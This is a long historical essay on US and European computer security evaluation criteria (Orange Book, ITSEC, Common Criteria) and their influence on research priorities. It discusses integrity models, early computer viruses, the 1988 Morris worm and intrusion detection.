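The National Research Council proposed a different order of work, in which independent reviewers would examine a product's design early, when serious mistakes still cost little to correct. The vendor would then release the product without waiting for a full examination of the finished code. Evaluators would study it in use, and an organised system would collect reports of security faults so that the vendor could fix them in later releases. The committee expected this "field evaluation" to cost less and to cope better with frequent new versions, but it based its plan on reasoning and offered no trial results. It admitted that the first customers would not get fully evaluated security, and that cautious buyers might wait.

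Because vendors had invested heavily in meeting the Orange Book, the committee suggested building the new criteria on its C2 and B1 classes rather than discarding it. The committee also proposed adding an assurance class above A1 for systems that held classified data.

### Europe separates the ratings

European governments were already trying looser criteria. In 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain published a joint draft of the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). They wanted to help their defence contractors compete with American suppliers, and the NSA's centre did not evaluate foreign vendors' products. They also objected to bundled ratings, which kept simple products out of the upper classes.

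The ITSEC draft gave each product separate ratings for functions and assurance. Five function classes, F1 to F5, roughly matched the functions of C1 to B3. Five more covered integrity, availability and network communications, and developers could claim any of these as well. Assurance ran from E0 to E6, where E6 required formal descriptions of the design and roughly matched A1. The developer of a small device with simple functions could therefore seek an E6 rating. The National Research Council considered this about the right amount of flexibility but noted two weaknesses. Products could only pass or fail the integrity and availability requirements. The draft also made evaluation harder by not requiring developers to isolate the parts of a system on which security depended.

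European vendors also chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, while US taxpayers had paid for NSA's evaluations. *Assurance and Sustainability* calls this a "pernicious innovation", because vendors looked for the laboratory that would charge least, finish soonest or ask the fewest questions. A government could in theory withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but none ever did.

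American officials were moving in the same direction. In December 1992 NSA and NIST issued draft Federal Criteria that separated functions from assurance. One of the people behind the Orange Book thought the draft went too far and complained that buyers would pick whatever they wanted and "get hurt real bad". In 1994 and 1995 the United States and its allies did most of the work on the Common Criteria, a single replacement for their national schemes that largely followed the European approach.

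| | Orange Book | ITSEC | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions | Each class has a fixed list | Ten classes, including integrity and availability | A separate list for each type of product, or the vendor's own |
| Assurance | Each class has a fixed level | E0 to E6, separate from functions | EAL1 to EAL7, though the US scheme has dropped these levels |
| Evaluator | NSA's centre | Licensed laboratories | Licensed laboratories for all but the highest levels |
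| Who pays | Taxpayers | Vendors | Vendors |

Under the Common Criteria, a group of users or vendors can write a protection profile, a list of requirements for a type of product such as a firewall. The vendor then writes a security target, which states what its product is supposed to do, and a laboratory checks the product against it. The assurance level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that a product with a higher level is not necessarily more secure, because it may have weaker security functions.

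The results partly support the European case for separating the ratings. In 2020, 85 of 1,472 certified products were at EAL6 or above, and French and German firms offered many smartcards at high levels. The Orange Book had served such small devices badly. But most commercial products went no higher than EAL4, so separating the ratings created little demand for stronger assurance in large systems.

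The new freedom also let vendors choose easy tests. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, some wrote profiles that covered the code that starts a device but left out most of its operating system. A 1999 profile for cash machines deliberately included no security policy. An evaluation in Germany could cost three times as much as one in Hungary, where laboratories were more lenient. Britain left the scheme in 2019. A fixed list would have prevented some of this abuse, so the people who defended bundling were partly right.

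### Evaluated products under attack

In the late 1990s independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software. Lipner writes that their work showed evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He had worked on the criteria and later ran Microsoft's programme for secure software development, so he was well placed to judge. But he cites a 2008 conference presentation and gives no measured comparison. A fair comparison would be difficult because most major operating systems had been evaluated and researchers tend to study popular products. The evidence shows that certified products could still have serious flaws, but it cannot show that evaluation had no effect.

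Later cases involved much higher assurance levels. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of failures in Common Criteria evaluations, cites ROCA, a weakness in how some security chips generated encryption keys. Laboratories had certified those chips as able to resist highly capable attackers. *SoK* also describes a certified payment terminal that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and inserting a paperclip. The terminal is weaker evidence, because *Assurance and Sustainability* describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the British authorities denied responsibility on the grounds that nobody had registered the evaluation with them and the terminals did not claim to be "certified".

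Some governments in the Common Criteria scheme were questioning its effectiveness by 2005, and they eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on large amounts of design documentation brought no benefit. In March 2014 the US scheme, the successor to NSA's evaluation centre, announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and that it would test only specified features from then on. Evaluating whole operating systems had been the Orange Book's main purpose, so the US government abandoned the method it had introduced 31 years earlier.

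The Common Criteria still had legal and commercial force in 2026. More than 30 countries recognised the certificates, and US agencies needed certified products for national security systems. An evaluation could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The United States had replaced assurance levels with "exact conformance", under which every firewall, for example, had to meet the same profile, and its vendor could claim nothing beyond it. The 2022 edition of the standard adopted this approach. So American policy had returned to fixed lists of functions, but without the Orange Book's upper levels of assurance.

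Patel, a former evaluator, describes problems that were familiar to vendors in the 1980s. Companies still submit design documents that are not based on the actual product. Many put the instructions for the certified configuration in a separate supplement, so an administrator can run a certified product for years without knowing that the supplement exists. Patel worked at one laboratory from 2019 to 2021 and does not estimate how common each problem is.

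The most basic difficulty is that a certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor fixes a security flaw, customers must either install the fix and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Certification schemes can extend a certificate to cover minor updates, but attackers often act before they do. In much of the software industry, outsiders now report flaws and vendors issue regular fixes, a practice close to the field evaluation that the National Research Council proposed in 1991.

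### What the counts say about research

The evaluation record is good evidence that vendors added enough features and paperwork to reach C2 or B1, and that most stopped there. It is weaker evidence that the Orange Book led them to add those features. ACF2 already met the object reuse requirement in 1984, a year after the criteria appeared, so its developers may have included the feature for their own reasons. Lipner leaves that question open but is more certain that government purchases were too small a share of the market to change how vendors built products in general.

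The record shows much less about researchers. The VAX security kernel took nine years and produced published research, but it is not among the 76 evaluations because Digital cancelled it before it earned a rating. A C2 evaluation of an existing product counts as one entry, although it might have required a lot of documentation and no new research. The dates are also misleading, because a rating in 1994 could reflect design decisions from the 1980s.

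Lipner believes that the Orange Book diverted "significant effort" by security researchers into "blind alleys". He took part for decades, so his judgement deserves to be taken seriously, but a count of products cannot confirm it. His criticism covers only mandatory access control and formal models of it, excessive documentation, and discretionary controls that customers never used. He does not include formal verification of software, which later succeeded with kernels such as seL4.

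## What funding, publications and participants say about research priorities

Lipner's complaint about "blind alleys" concerns how researchers spent their time. Budgets, conference papers and participants' recollections are more direct evidence of that than product ratings. The clearest statement about funding comes from a National Research Council committee, which found in 1991 that most of the Defense Department's funding for basic research on computer security concerned nondisclosure, or confidentiality. The committee gave no breakdown in dollars, so this is an expert judgement, not a measurement.

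### Who paid, and for what

| Sponsor | Security research it paid for |
|---|---|
| Air Force, until 1976 | The Bell–LaPadula and Case Western models; MITRE's first kernel; labels for a Multics system at the Pentagon; part of the project to rebuild Multics around a kernel |
| ARPA | ADEPT-50; part of the Multics kernel project; by the late 1970s, all or part of the work on SCOMP and on kernels at SDC, Ford Aerospace and UCLA |
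| NSA | PSOS; network security and uses of encryption; other work at SRI and MITRE |
| National Science Foundation | RAND's work on a theory of data security; the 1976 undecidability proof |
| NIST | Workshops on integrity, but no significant research grants |

Most of the defence projects in the table aimed to keep secrets from users with lower clearances. UCLA's kernel was an exception, as it was not multilevel. At the Pentagon, the Air Force included this research in a purchase contract. It wanted programmers with secret clearances to develop models on the same machine where analysts would run them on top secret data, so the contract required Honeywell to add MITRE's model of multilevel security to Multics.

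The money was less dependable than the list suggests. Schell combined funds from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell to rebuild Multics, but the arrangement collapsed in 1976. Although the Air Force had commissioned the definition of security, its headquarters never fully backed the project, and some of its senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. By Lipner's account, the disagreement was about whether the government should pay for such work, not about what security meant.

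In 1980 Walker still described verification as his initiative's main technology effort. According to the National Research Council, after the evaluation centre opened in 1981 the Defense Department shifted its emphasis from basic research to writing and applying criteria and building systems for its own missions. The Orange Book may therefore have affected research partly by drawing money and attention away from it.

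Little of the department's remaining security research took place at universities. NSA's support for academics seemed limited, but the committee could not trace it properly because NSA kept some grants secret and routed others through different agencies. In August 1990 NSA announced a university programme that paid only for summer projects.

The Computer Security Act gave NIST a broader definition of computer security, which included the loss and modification of data, but it did not change who had money for research. NIST held workshops on integrity, but no significant research funding followed, and a small budget limited even its internal work. In 1991 the committee wanted ARPA and NIST to build a system that protected the integrity of data, because researchers had proposed models but had no working examples to test them with. By then defence sponsors had been paying for working examples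 of systems that protected confidentiality for about 20 years.

Computer scientists outside security also worried about military influence. The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?* describes a preliminary study by a committee of theorists in the Association for Computing Machinery. The committee found that support for computer science from four federal sources grew from more than $50 million in 1976 to an estimated $500 million or more about a decade later, and it questioned the effects of the Defense Department's very large share. The figures cover the whole discipline, so they cannot show that sponsors skewed security research. They do suggest that something other than a general shortage of federal money kept university computer scientists out of security.

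### How researchers created demand for their work

The budgets fit an account in which officials defined a problem and paid researchers to work on it, but a participant's memoir describes researchers also influencing officials. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that military funding in the 1970s was "limited and shaky" because nobody had a validated statement of what the services needed. The services often cancelled studies to pay for weapons and equipment. In response, he writes, "the researchers mobilized to create legitimate demand" for security research.

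One of their methods was to have teams of experts, known as tiger teams, try to break into commercial systems. The teams almost always succeeded. The best-known Air Force team included Schell and Lipner, who were also working on the proposed remedy. Schell's commanding officer had told him to get "expert opinion" behind the programme, which led to the Anderson panel. Its organisers recruited members from NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency partly for their expertise and partly to give the report those agencies' implied endorsement.

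Schaefer's admission is more credible because he was one of the researchers he describes, and it reflects poorly on him. The threat was real, since the teams did take control of the machines. But his admission means that the official statement of the problem was partly a case for funding, written by people who hoped to do the work. Once the government had accepted the statement, it could also guide contractors who had no part in writing it.

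Schaefer lists 18 people, including himself, Anderson, Schell, Lipner and Weissman, who met in two working groups during the 1970s. RAND hosted one group. Walker organised the other at ARPA, and it became the nucleus of the Computer Security Initiative. Because the same small group of people advised the sponsors and carried out or managed the projects, it is hard to say whether the sponsors or the researchers set the research priorities.

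### What the main conference published

The Symposium on Security and Privacy, run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), was the field's leading academic meeting. It began in 1980 with 46 participants. Some of the same people organised the symposium and the defence programme, so the symposium's record is not independent of that programme. Schell was general chair in 1982 while he was deputy director of the evaluation centre. IEEE's *History of the Security and Privacy Symposium* lists Schaefer as general chair for 1983 and Peter Tasker of MITRE for 1984, and both men contributed to the Orange Book.

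*Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 13,134 papers from 11 security conferences into 100 topics, then measured how quickly the number of papers on each topic rose or fell. The figures below are the average yearly change in the number of papers, so 1.8 means about 1.8 more papers each year than the year before.

| Period | Fastest growth | Steepest decline |
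|---|---|---|
| 1980–1991 | Trusted systems (1.8), information flow (1.3), secure databases (1.2) | Digital signatures and cryptographic weaknesses (0.1 each) |
| 1992–2003 | Intrusion detection (2.4), trust management (0.9), access control (0.8) | Secure databases and information flow (0.7 each), database concurrency (0.5) |

All three topics that grew in the first period were close to the military's concerns, and two of them declined in the second. We would expect this pattern if the definition had guided research and then lost influence, but also if researchers had simply moved to networks when everyone else did. Demir and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right because they left funding out of their analysis, as university departments rarely publish their budgets.

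The early numbers are also small. The first year of data has 19 papers, and for most of the 1980s the data come from the IEEE symposium alone. The study covers conferences chosen by their present-day ranking and leaves out journals, specialist cryptography meetings and the government's own National Computer Security Conference. Demir and colleagues note that their method can also miss broad subjects, such as "formal methods". The study is therefore fair evidence that research concentrated on trusted systems, but it cannot measure the shift towards formal proof.

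The same study offers some evidence of shared vocabulary. "Kernel" remained among the words that most often appeared close to "security" in abstracts until about 1999, more than 20 years after the Air Force stopped paying for its kernel. Not every instance reflects the military's idea, because the word also refers to the core of any operating system.

The symposium's headings give a rough idea of how prominent formal work was. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists the sessions for 1982 (*3rd S&P 1982*) and 1988 (*9th S&P 1988*), and IEEE (1995) lists the topics of the 1995 proceedings. Three years can only illustrate a trend, and organisers may have grouped the papers for convenience.

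| Year | Sessions or topics |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Security models; systems and their analysis; privacy, progress and reality; cryptography; secure networks and communications |
| 1988 | Formal security models; distributed systems; database security; analysis of secure systems; integrity models; verification; models of secure distributed systems; secure databases |
| 1995 | Commerce; networks; operating systems; formal multilevel models; limiting covert channels; weaknesses in systems; protocols |

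Formal models and verification had their own sessions at the 1988 symposium, and "multilevel" appeared in four of the 24 titles, compared with one of 20 in 1982. But the 1988 programme also included four papers on integrity, a year after Clark and Wilson published their model for business. In the verification session, Che-Fu Yu and Virgil Gligor presented a formal method for preventing denial of service, so some researchers were already applying proof to a problem that the Orange Book had largely left out. This weakens the evaluation centre's argument that nobody had formal models of availability, although the National Research Council still thought in 1991 that the field lacked clean ones. By 1995 the symposium opened with a session on commerce, for which dblp's *16th S&P 1995* lists papers on online auctions and prepaid meters.

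In *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium*, a history by insiders, Neumann, Bishop and colleagues identify 1984 as the year "Formal Methodism" began to dominate. Its supporters thought they would soon master source-code proof and that the compiled machine code would be the hard part. Neumann and colleagues also remark that 1987 papers on combining secure components ensured that the formal researchers "would continue being funded". The remark is half a joke, but it suggests that participants saw a connection between formal work and funding.

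They date the beginning of the end to 1989, which they call the "Year of the Virus". A worm had spread across the internet the previous November, and the 1989 symposium had four papers and a panel on viruses and intrusion detection. The Orange Book was still in force, and the government had not revised its definition of computer security. By their account, the worm changed the symposium's programme within six months, faster than any official text had.

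The published record also lags behind the research. Weissman gave a well-received talk on Blacker at the 1988 symposium, but the authorities did not clear the paper for publication until 1992. Agencies classified some of the work on covert channels. Anyone counting papers will therefore miss part of the defence research and misdate some of the rest.

Work outside the military definition of computer security could reach the main conference and find readers. *Security Papers from the 1980s* ranks conference papers by later citations, and its top paper for 1989 is Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall model, with 1,518 citations. The model is about conflicts of interest in business, such as an adviser who sees the confidential files of two competing clients. The next paper, an analysis of the 1988 worm, has 359. Neumann and colleagues say that Clark and Wilson's paper was also among the most cited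 of its time. However, citations collected decades later are weak evidence of what sponsors wanted in the 1980s.

### What the participants concluded

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negative effects appear to outweigh the positive ones. He credits it with making vendors more aware of security and leading governments towards international cooperation on evaluation. The negative effects he cites are the blind alleys and the cost of features that customers did not value.

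His later programme at Microsoft relied on a company's own engineering process instead of government ratings, so he had reason to prefer that approach. But he had also worked on the Air Force's projects at MITRE, and at the 1982 symposium he presented a paper on using mandatory controls in commercial applications, so he is criticising work he once promoted. He writes that the documents refuted his own recollections "in more than a few cases". He did not have the government's internal records, and he does not estimate how many researchers pursued the unproductive lines of research.

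Schaefer's early experience at the Pentagon supports his view of mandatory controls. In 1967 and 1968 he travelled there every week from California to help military users of ADEPT-50. The system gave each new file the highest classification its creator had reached, and limited access to people who were allowed to read everything the creator had opened in that session. Users often locked themselves out of their own work or found that nobody else could read it. These rules confused and frustrated them several years before the Air Force paid for the Bell–LaPadula model. But they kept using the system into the 1970s, so the rules did not make it useless.

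Schaefer nevertheless presents the Orange Book as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles. On that view, the criteria recorded the results of research more than they directed it. He worked at the evaluation centre and helped write the criteria, which gives him a reason to see them this way. He also co-wrote the symposium history with three others, so the two accounts are not independent.

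In that history, Neumann and colleagues suggest that the centre's priorities may have removed the incentive to invest in "harder alternatives". Neumann had worked on PSOS, one of the most ambitious designs of the period, and might well have wanted more work like it. Lipner, by contrast, thinks the scheme drew too much effort into formal models of mandatory security. Both could be right, since a company might have spent its money on paperwork for a C2 rating while researchers kept refining models for systems that few companies would build.

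Schell had a larger stake in the programme than any of these witnesses. He commissioned the Anderson study, named the security kernel and helped run the evaluation centre. Covert channels and System Z largely refute his claim that a kernel built to the model was "penetration-proof". Bell defended the model more modestly, saying it was deliberately limited. If Bell is right, the fault lies more with the officials who made it a general requirement than with the model itself.

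Interviews have not settled why those officials moved from commissioning secure systems to rating commercial ones, a change that took the definition into the commercial market. Walker drove the change but, as Lipner notes, did not mention it in his 2012 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, a computing history archive at the University of Minnesota. Sheila Brand, the Orange Book's principal author, traced it to a 1977 workshop that Walker attended, but the workshop's report does not explicitly call for evaluating commercial products.

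### Other reasons for the turn to proof

Computer scientists had their own reasons to want provable programs, and their movement began before military money supported it. In the early 1970s Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare inspired system developers to divide their designs into ordered layers, in which no module depended on one above it. David Parnas showed how modules could hide their internal workings from one another. These methods suited security because tiger teams had found that they could exploit circular dependencies between parts of a system. The Defense Department then sponsored Euclid, a programming language designed to make systems fully verifiable.

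Work in Europe suggests that research on proving systems correct did not depend on the American definition of security. The National Research Council described European programmes that funded formal methods and safety analysis as part of building up the region's industry. One of them, ProCoS, aimed at provably correct systems for uses where a failure could kill someone. Britain's Ministry of Defence had also adopted a policy requiring stringent assurance techniques for software that affected human safety. The council's committee thought that computer safety, unlike security, had "no constituency in the United States". Official concern with safety had led to much the same technique in Europe, so the American definition better explains which properties US researchers tried to prove than why they used proof at all.

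Confidentiality was also attractive for technical reasons. In the early 1970s Schaefer's military and commercial clients asked for many kinds of access rule. Some wanted files to open only at certain hours or for people in a certain role. A company might let a salary administrator change pay only within one department, and only if the new salary stayed below a set percentage of the manager's. Labels and clearances were much simpler. Schaefer recalls that the 1976 undecidability result also seemed to rule out basing high-assurance systems on discretionary rules alone. The theorem didn't prove that much, but researchers who believed it did had a reason to prefer military labels even without a military sponsor.

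Mathematical models of the military's rules also predate the programme that made them official. Weissman asked Schaefer to write a formal version of ADEPT-50's security policy in 1967, five years before the Anderson panel met. Schaefer says that it followed the model in the Ware report, but the task force did not deliver that report until 1970, so he may have conflated two memories. Either way, ARPA funded the system and the rules were the military's. The episode suggests that formal models did not originate with the Anderson report, but it is not evidence against defence influence in general.

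The shortage of academics may matter most. Fewer than 6 percent of the roughly 316 people at the 1988 symposium came from universities. At a leading operating systems conference the following year, about 36 percent came from American universities. Only six of the 66 listed participants at NIST's January 1989 workshop on integrity, a subject outside the military's main concern, were American academics. The narrow definition cannot be the whole reason that academics stayed away, since so few came when a civilian agency offered a broader one.

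The National Research Council gave other reasons. Sponsors sometimes demanded secrecy, which conflicted with academics' need to publish. Universities found it hard to build the large demonstration systems that security research required, and results about one part of a system could become irrelevant when another part changed. Academics did plenty of theoretical work on cryptography and number theory, but few projects dealt with the security of whole systems. The field also had few professors and so trained few students, which prolonged the shortage. The Office of Naval Research told the committee that a lack of qualified people was a major obstacle to expanding its programme.

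There is little sign that the definition steered large numbers of university researchers away from other security problems, because few of them were working on system security at all. Its influence was strongest among the contractors and research institutes that depended on defence money. Those organisations did most of the system security research for much of the 1970s and 1980s.

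## Which security problems fell outside the definition

Problems that the Defense Department did not count as security may have waited years for serious study if most people working on secure systems depended on defence money. In *One View of A Critical National Need* (1997), Spafford, who headed a security laboratory at Purdue University, wrote that military funding had kept researchers focused on multilevel systems, covert channels, theoretical models, cryptography and statistical intrusion detection. The topics he listed as neglected included integrity, availability, network security, malicious software and tools for everyday computers. His claim needs to be checked for each topic, because he gave no dates and was asking for money for university centres like his own.

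Willis Ware's *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987) had already offered an innocent explanation for the gaps. The RAND paper reviewed the origins of official policy and how commercial threats differed from the government's. The task force had copied its rules from those for classified paper documents, where, according to Ware, there is "little beyond" access control. A paper document does not run programs or process its own contents, so the old rules did not cover either.

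Of the seven problems below, only commercial integrity shows a delay that the definition probably caused.

| Problem | Landmark work | Did the definition delay research? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of business records | 1977, 1987 | Delayed |
| Viruses | 1984 | Unclear |
| Attacks across networks | 1988 | Unclear |
| Intrusion detection | 1980, 1987 | Unaffected, and probably helped |
| Usability | 1975, 1996, 1999 | Unclear |
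| Economics of security | 2001 | Unaffected |
| Independent flaw-finding | 1990s | Unclear; two statutes with definitions of their own limited it |

### Business records and the two-person rule

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that businesses worry mainly about the integrity of their data, and that protecting it requires different mechanisms from those that protect secrets. The two main ideas in their model come from bookkeeping. People may change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, and no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive job.

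Suppose a bank customer wants to move $50,000 from an account holding $80,000 to one holding $20,000. Under the model, the transfer could work like this:

1. A clerk enters the request through an entry program, which checks it and stores it as pending.
2. A supervisor approves it through a second program, which the clerk has no permission to run.
3. A posting program subtracts $50,000 from the first account and adds it to the second. The balances become $30,000 and $70,000, and the total is still $100,000.
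4. A checking program later confirms that the totals agree, and a log shows who did what.

The computer enforces these steps with a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data. The supervisor can use the approval program on pending transfers but can't open the balances file in a text editor, because that combination isn't on the list. Someone must also certify that each program works correctly, and that person isn't allowed to run it.

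Military labels cannot express this rule. The clerk and the supervisor both need to see the accounts, so they would have the same clearance. A label that allowed the supervisor to change the balances would allow it with any program and without the clerk. The Bell–LaPadula model even lets people with low clearances add to files they are not cleared to read. This doesn't reveal secrets, but in a bank it could let someone add false entries to the accounts.

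Kenneth Biba's integrity labels, which MITRE developed for the Air Force and published in 1977, reverse the military rules. No one may write to data of higher integrity than their own, or read data of lower integrity. These rules protect accounts from an untrustworthy program, but they still cannot require two people to agree.

Other people in the field already had suitable ideas. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended mechanisms that need two keys. Boebert and Kain presented type enforcement, a practical alternative to integrity levels, at the National Computer Security Conference in October 1985, according to Landberg's *Bibliography for Computer Viruses* (1988). In type enforcement, a central mechanism decides which programs may handle which kinds of data. Tinto explained in *Computer Viruses* (1989), a technical report from NSA's evaluation centre, that such a system could easily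 enforce a bank's rules. Tellers could change only certain fields in certain accounts during office hours, and would need a supervisor's authorisation above $1,000 and the manager's above $5,000.

Officials responded quickly to Clark and Wilson's paper, which appeared at the IEEE symposium in April 1987. By October, the evaluation centre and the National Bureau of Standards were co-sponsoring a workshop, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. But working systems did not follow. The ratings gave no credit for functions outside their fixed lists, as the National Research Council complained in 1991, and no sponsor had paid for a prototype.

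The definition therefore seems to have delayed the building of such systems more than the thinking behind them. Some vendors went beyond the ratings. Tinto noted that Honeywell's SCOMP had integrity labels as well as secrecy labels. Banks could also write two-person rules into their application programs without waiting for the government, so the delay mainly affected operating systems.

### Viruses that move towards the secrets

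In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, thought of a self-copying program during a security seminar. His adviser, Leonard Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. When someone runs an infected program, the virus acts with that person's permissions, so it can infect every program they are allowed to modify.

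*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes tests that Cohen ran with the administrators' consent. He deliberately avoided exploiting implementation flaws because he wanted to show that the fault lay in security policy, not in careless programming. The first virus took eight hours to write. It gained full control of the system in half an hour on average, and in five minutes on its fastest run, according to *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003).

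The Bell–LaPadula model does not stop a virus from spreading to higher security levels. Suppose an uncleared programmer puts an infected game in an unclassified file. An analyst with a secret clearance may run it, because the model lets users read files below their clearance. The virus then runs at the secret level and can infect secret programs, which someone with a top secret clearance may run. It cannot carry top secret data down to lower levels, but it can erase that data or jam the machine. Cohen pointed out that the programmers with the lowest clearances therefore have to be the most trusted, because everyone above them can use their programs.

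Under Biba's rules, a virus spreads the other way, from high-integrity programs to low-integrity ones. A system that used both sets of rules with the same divisions would confine a virus to one level, but users at different levels could no longer share anything. Cohen thought this isolation was the only provably safe policy, but that it was unacceptable to people who wanted to benefit from each other's work.

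He also proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Suppose a perfect detector existed. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other files if the detector labels it harmless, and does nothing if the detector labels it a virus. The detector would be wrong in both cases. Like the 1976 result on access rights, this proof rules out a perfect general method but not useful tools. By the late 1980s, companies were selling programs that recognised particular viruses.

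Defence officials had opportunities to learn about Cohen's work on viruses. Landberg lists his first paper in the proceedings of a September 1984 conference run by the Defense Department and the National Bureau of Standards. *Computer Virus Infections*, a since-declassified article from an NSA journal, called the threat "very real" and cited Cohen's experiments on four types of system. But nearly five years after the conference, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that the defence research agency DARPA, NIST and NSA's evaluation centre were doing no research specifically on viruses (*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, 1989).

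The official definition may have contributed to this by making viruses look like a familiar problem. Tinto treated them as a kind of Trojan horse and argued that the Orange Book already contained most of the available defences, though he called those defences partial and asked for more research. His claim was fair for large shared machines, where labels would at least confine the damage, but most viruses attacked personal computers, which lacked even the protections that class C1 required.

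The Pentagon's definition cannot fully explain the neglect of virus research if academic reviewers at a civilian agency saw no problem, as Cohen's accounts suggest. He told Lemos that the National Science Foundation had refused him money about three years after his 1984 paper because the subject "wasn't of current interest". In *Interview with Fred Cohen* he dated a rejection to 1988 and blamed reviewers who had denied that computer viruses could exist. Both accounts come from Cohen himself, and they may describe different proposals. Viruses were also still rare in 1988, when no more than about one new one appeared each month.

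### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had written it. His father was chief scientist at the NSA's evaluation centre. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford called the program a worm because it ran by itself, whereas a virus needs someone to run the program it has infected.

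The worm attacked two types of computer running Berkeley's version of Unix, and it had four ways of spreading:

- **The finger service** gave out names and telephone numbers. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but did not check the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote part of the program's working memory and made it run the worm's commands.
- **Sendmail**, the standard mail program, had a debugging option that let a remote user send commands instead of a message. Many sites had left it switched on.
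- **Passwords** were easy to guess. The worm tried users' names, a list of 432 words and then the computer's own dictionary, and compared the results with a scrambled password file that anyone could read. Some sites found that this method broke more than half their passwords.
- **Trusted machines** accepted users from one another without asking for a password, so one infected computer could open up its neighbours.

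Morris had included a check to stop copies piling up on one machine, but one copy in seven skipped it. At the University of Utah, the load on a main computer rose to about ten times its normal level within an hour. The worm made computers too busy to use, but it destroyed no files and did not reach classified systems. The Orange Book's ratings barely covered availability failures like this one.

The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is unreliable. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the computers at MIT, a rate someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000, and Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000. Estimates of the cost ran from $100,000 to $10 million. University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm, and most sites were clear within two days.

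Officials at the evaluation centre immediately asked themselves whether their ratings would have helped. Tinto examined three of the worm's methods and estimated what evaluators would have found:

| Weakness | Evaluation at C1 to B1 | Evaluation at B2 to A1 | What the centre would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input in the finger service | Probably missed | Moderate chance of discovery | Nothing |
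| Sendmail's debugging option | Moderate chance of discovery | Almost certain discovery | A description in the documentation |
| Readable password file | Discovery | Discovery | A correction |

The centre would not have required a fix in the first two cases, because the programs lay outside the trusted computing base and their flaws did not affect how the access policy was enforced. Tinto thought most vendors would have fixed the finger service anyway. The higher classes would also have limited the damage. At B2, privileged programs could not depend on unevaluated code. At B3, administrators could not run such code while using their special privileges, which would have made it hard for an infection to take over the whole machine.

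No class would have reliably stopped the worm from spreading between ordinary users' accounts or overloading their computers. Evaluators at B2 and above looked for ways to monopolise a machine, but their findings did not affect the rating because nobody had an objective way to measure the problem. Tinto worked for the centre and had good reason to defend its criteria, so these admissions are persuasive. His estimates are still one expert's judgement, since nobody released the worm on a network of rated machines.

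DARPA responded by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, and it could advise sites but not give them orders. GAO reported that CERT was created in mid-November to serve all the internet's research users. Spafford recalled that a break-in on 29 November prompted its creation, and that it was meant only for two defence-sponsored networks. GAO's date is probably more reliable, because GAO was writing within months and had discussed a draft with DARPA. On either account, a defence agency took only about a month to set up an organisation to deal with an availability problem.

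That speed makes it hard to argue that the definition kept defence officials from seeing network attacks as a security problem. The main programming error was not new either, since James Anderson's 1972 study had described a similar failure to check addresses. GAO heard that many of the people running the affected computers were researchers who did the job part-time and cared little about security. Vendors might take six to nine months to include a fix in their next release. A broader definition might have led sponsors to give ordinary network programs more attention, but it would not have made universities install the improved programs.

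### Intrusion detection, paid for by the military

Defence sponsors paid for research on intrusion detection as well as for models and proofs. An intrusion detection system is designed on the assumption that some attacks will get past the access controls, so it searches records of what users do for signs of them. *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, a collection of the field's founding documents, includes James Anderson's 1972 study and his April 1980 report, *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*. In the 1980 report, written for a government client, Anderson worked out how security officers could use a computer's audit records to spot outsiders, insiders using someone else's account, and insiders misusing their own.

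Dorothy Denning of SRI turned this into a general model with Navy funding. She presented *An Intrusion-Detection Model* at the IEEE symposium in 1986 and published it in a journal in 1987. Her system keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when new activity differs too much from it.

One of her tests uses the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the values usually vary. The system raises an alarm if a new value is more than *d* standard deviations from the average. The chance of an alarm in normal use is at most 1/*d*², whatever the pattern of the data, by Chebyshev's inequality. Suppose an analyst opens 50 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If *d* is 4, the system raises an alarm above 90 files, and the chance of a false alarm on a normal day is at most 1 in 16.

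False alarms on one day in 16 would be far too frequent on a system with hundreds of users, though 1/16 is the maximum and most real patterns would produce fewer. A patient spy could also stay below 90. The method therefore doesn't give the kind of guarantee that a proof of a security kernel was meant to give, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which flaw an attacker will use.

This work suited the Orange Book better than it might seem, because systems from class C2 upwards already had to keep a protected audit log. Tinto thought early results from detection systems were promising and presented the systems as an extension of that requirement. The military also had an interest in detecting cleared insiders who copied secrets, because labels do not stop people from reading what they are allowed to read.

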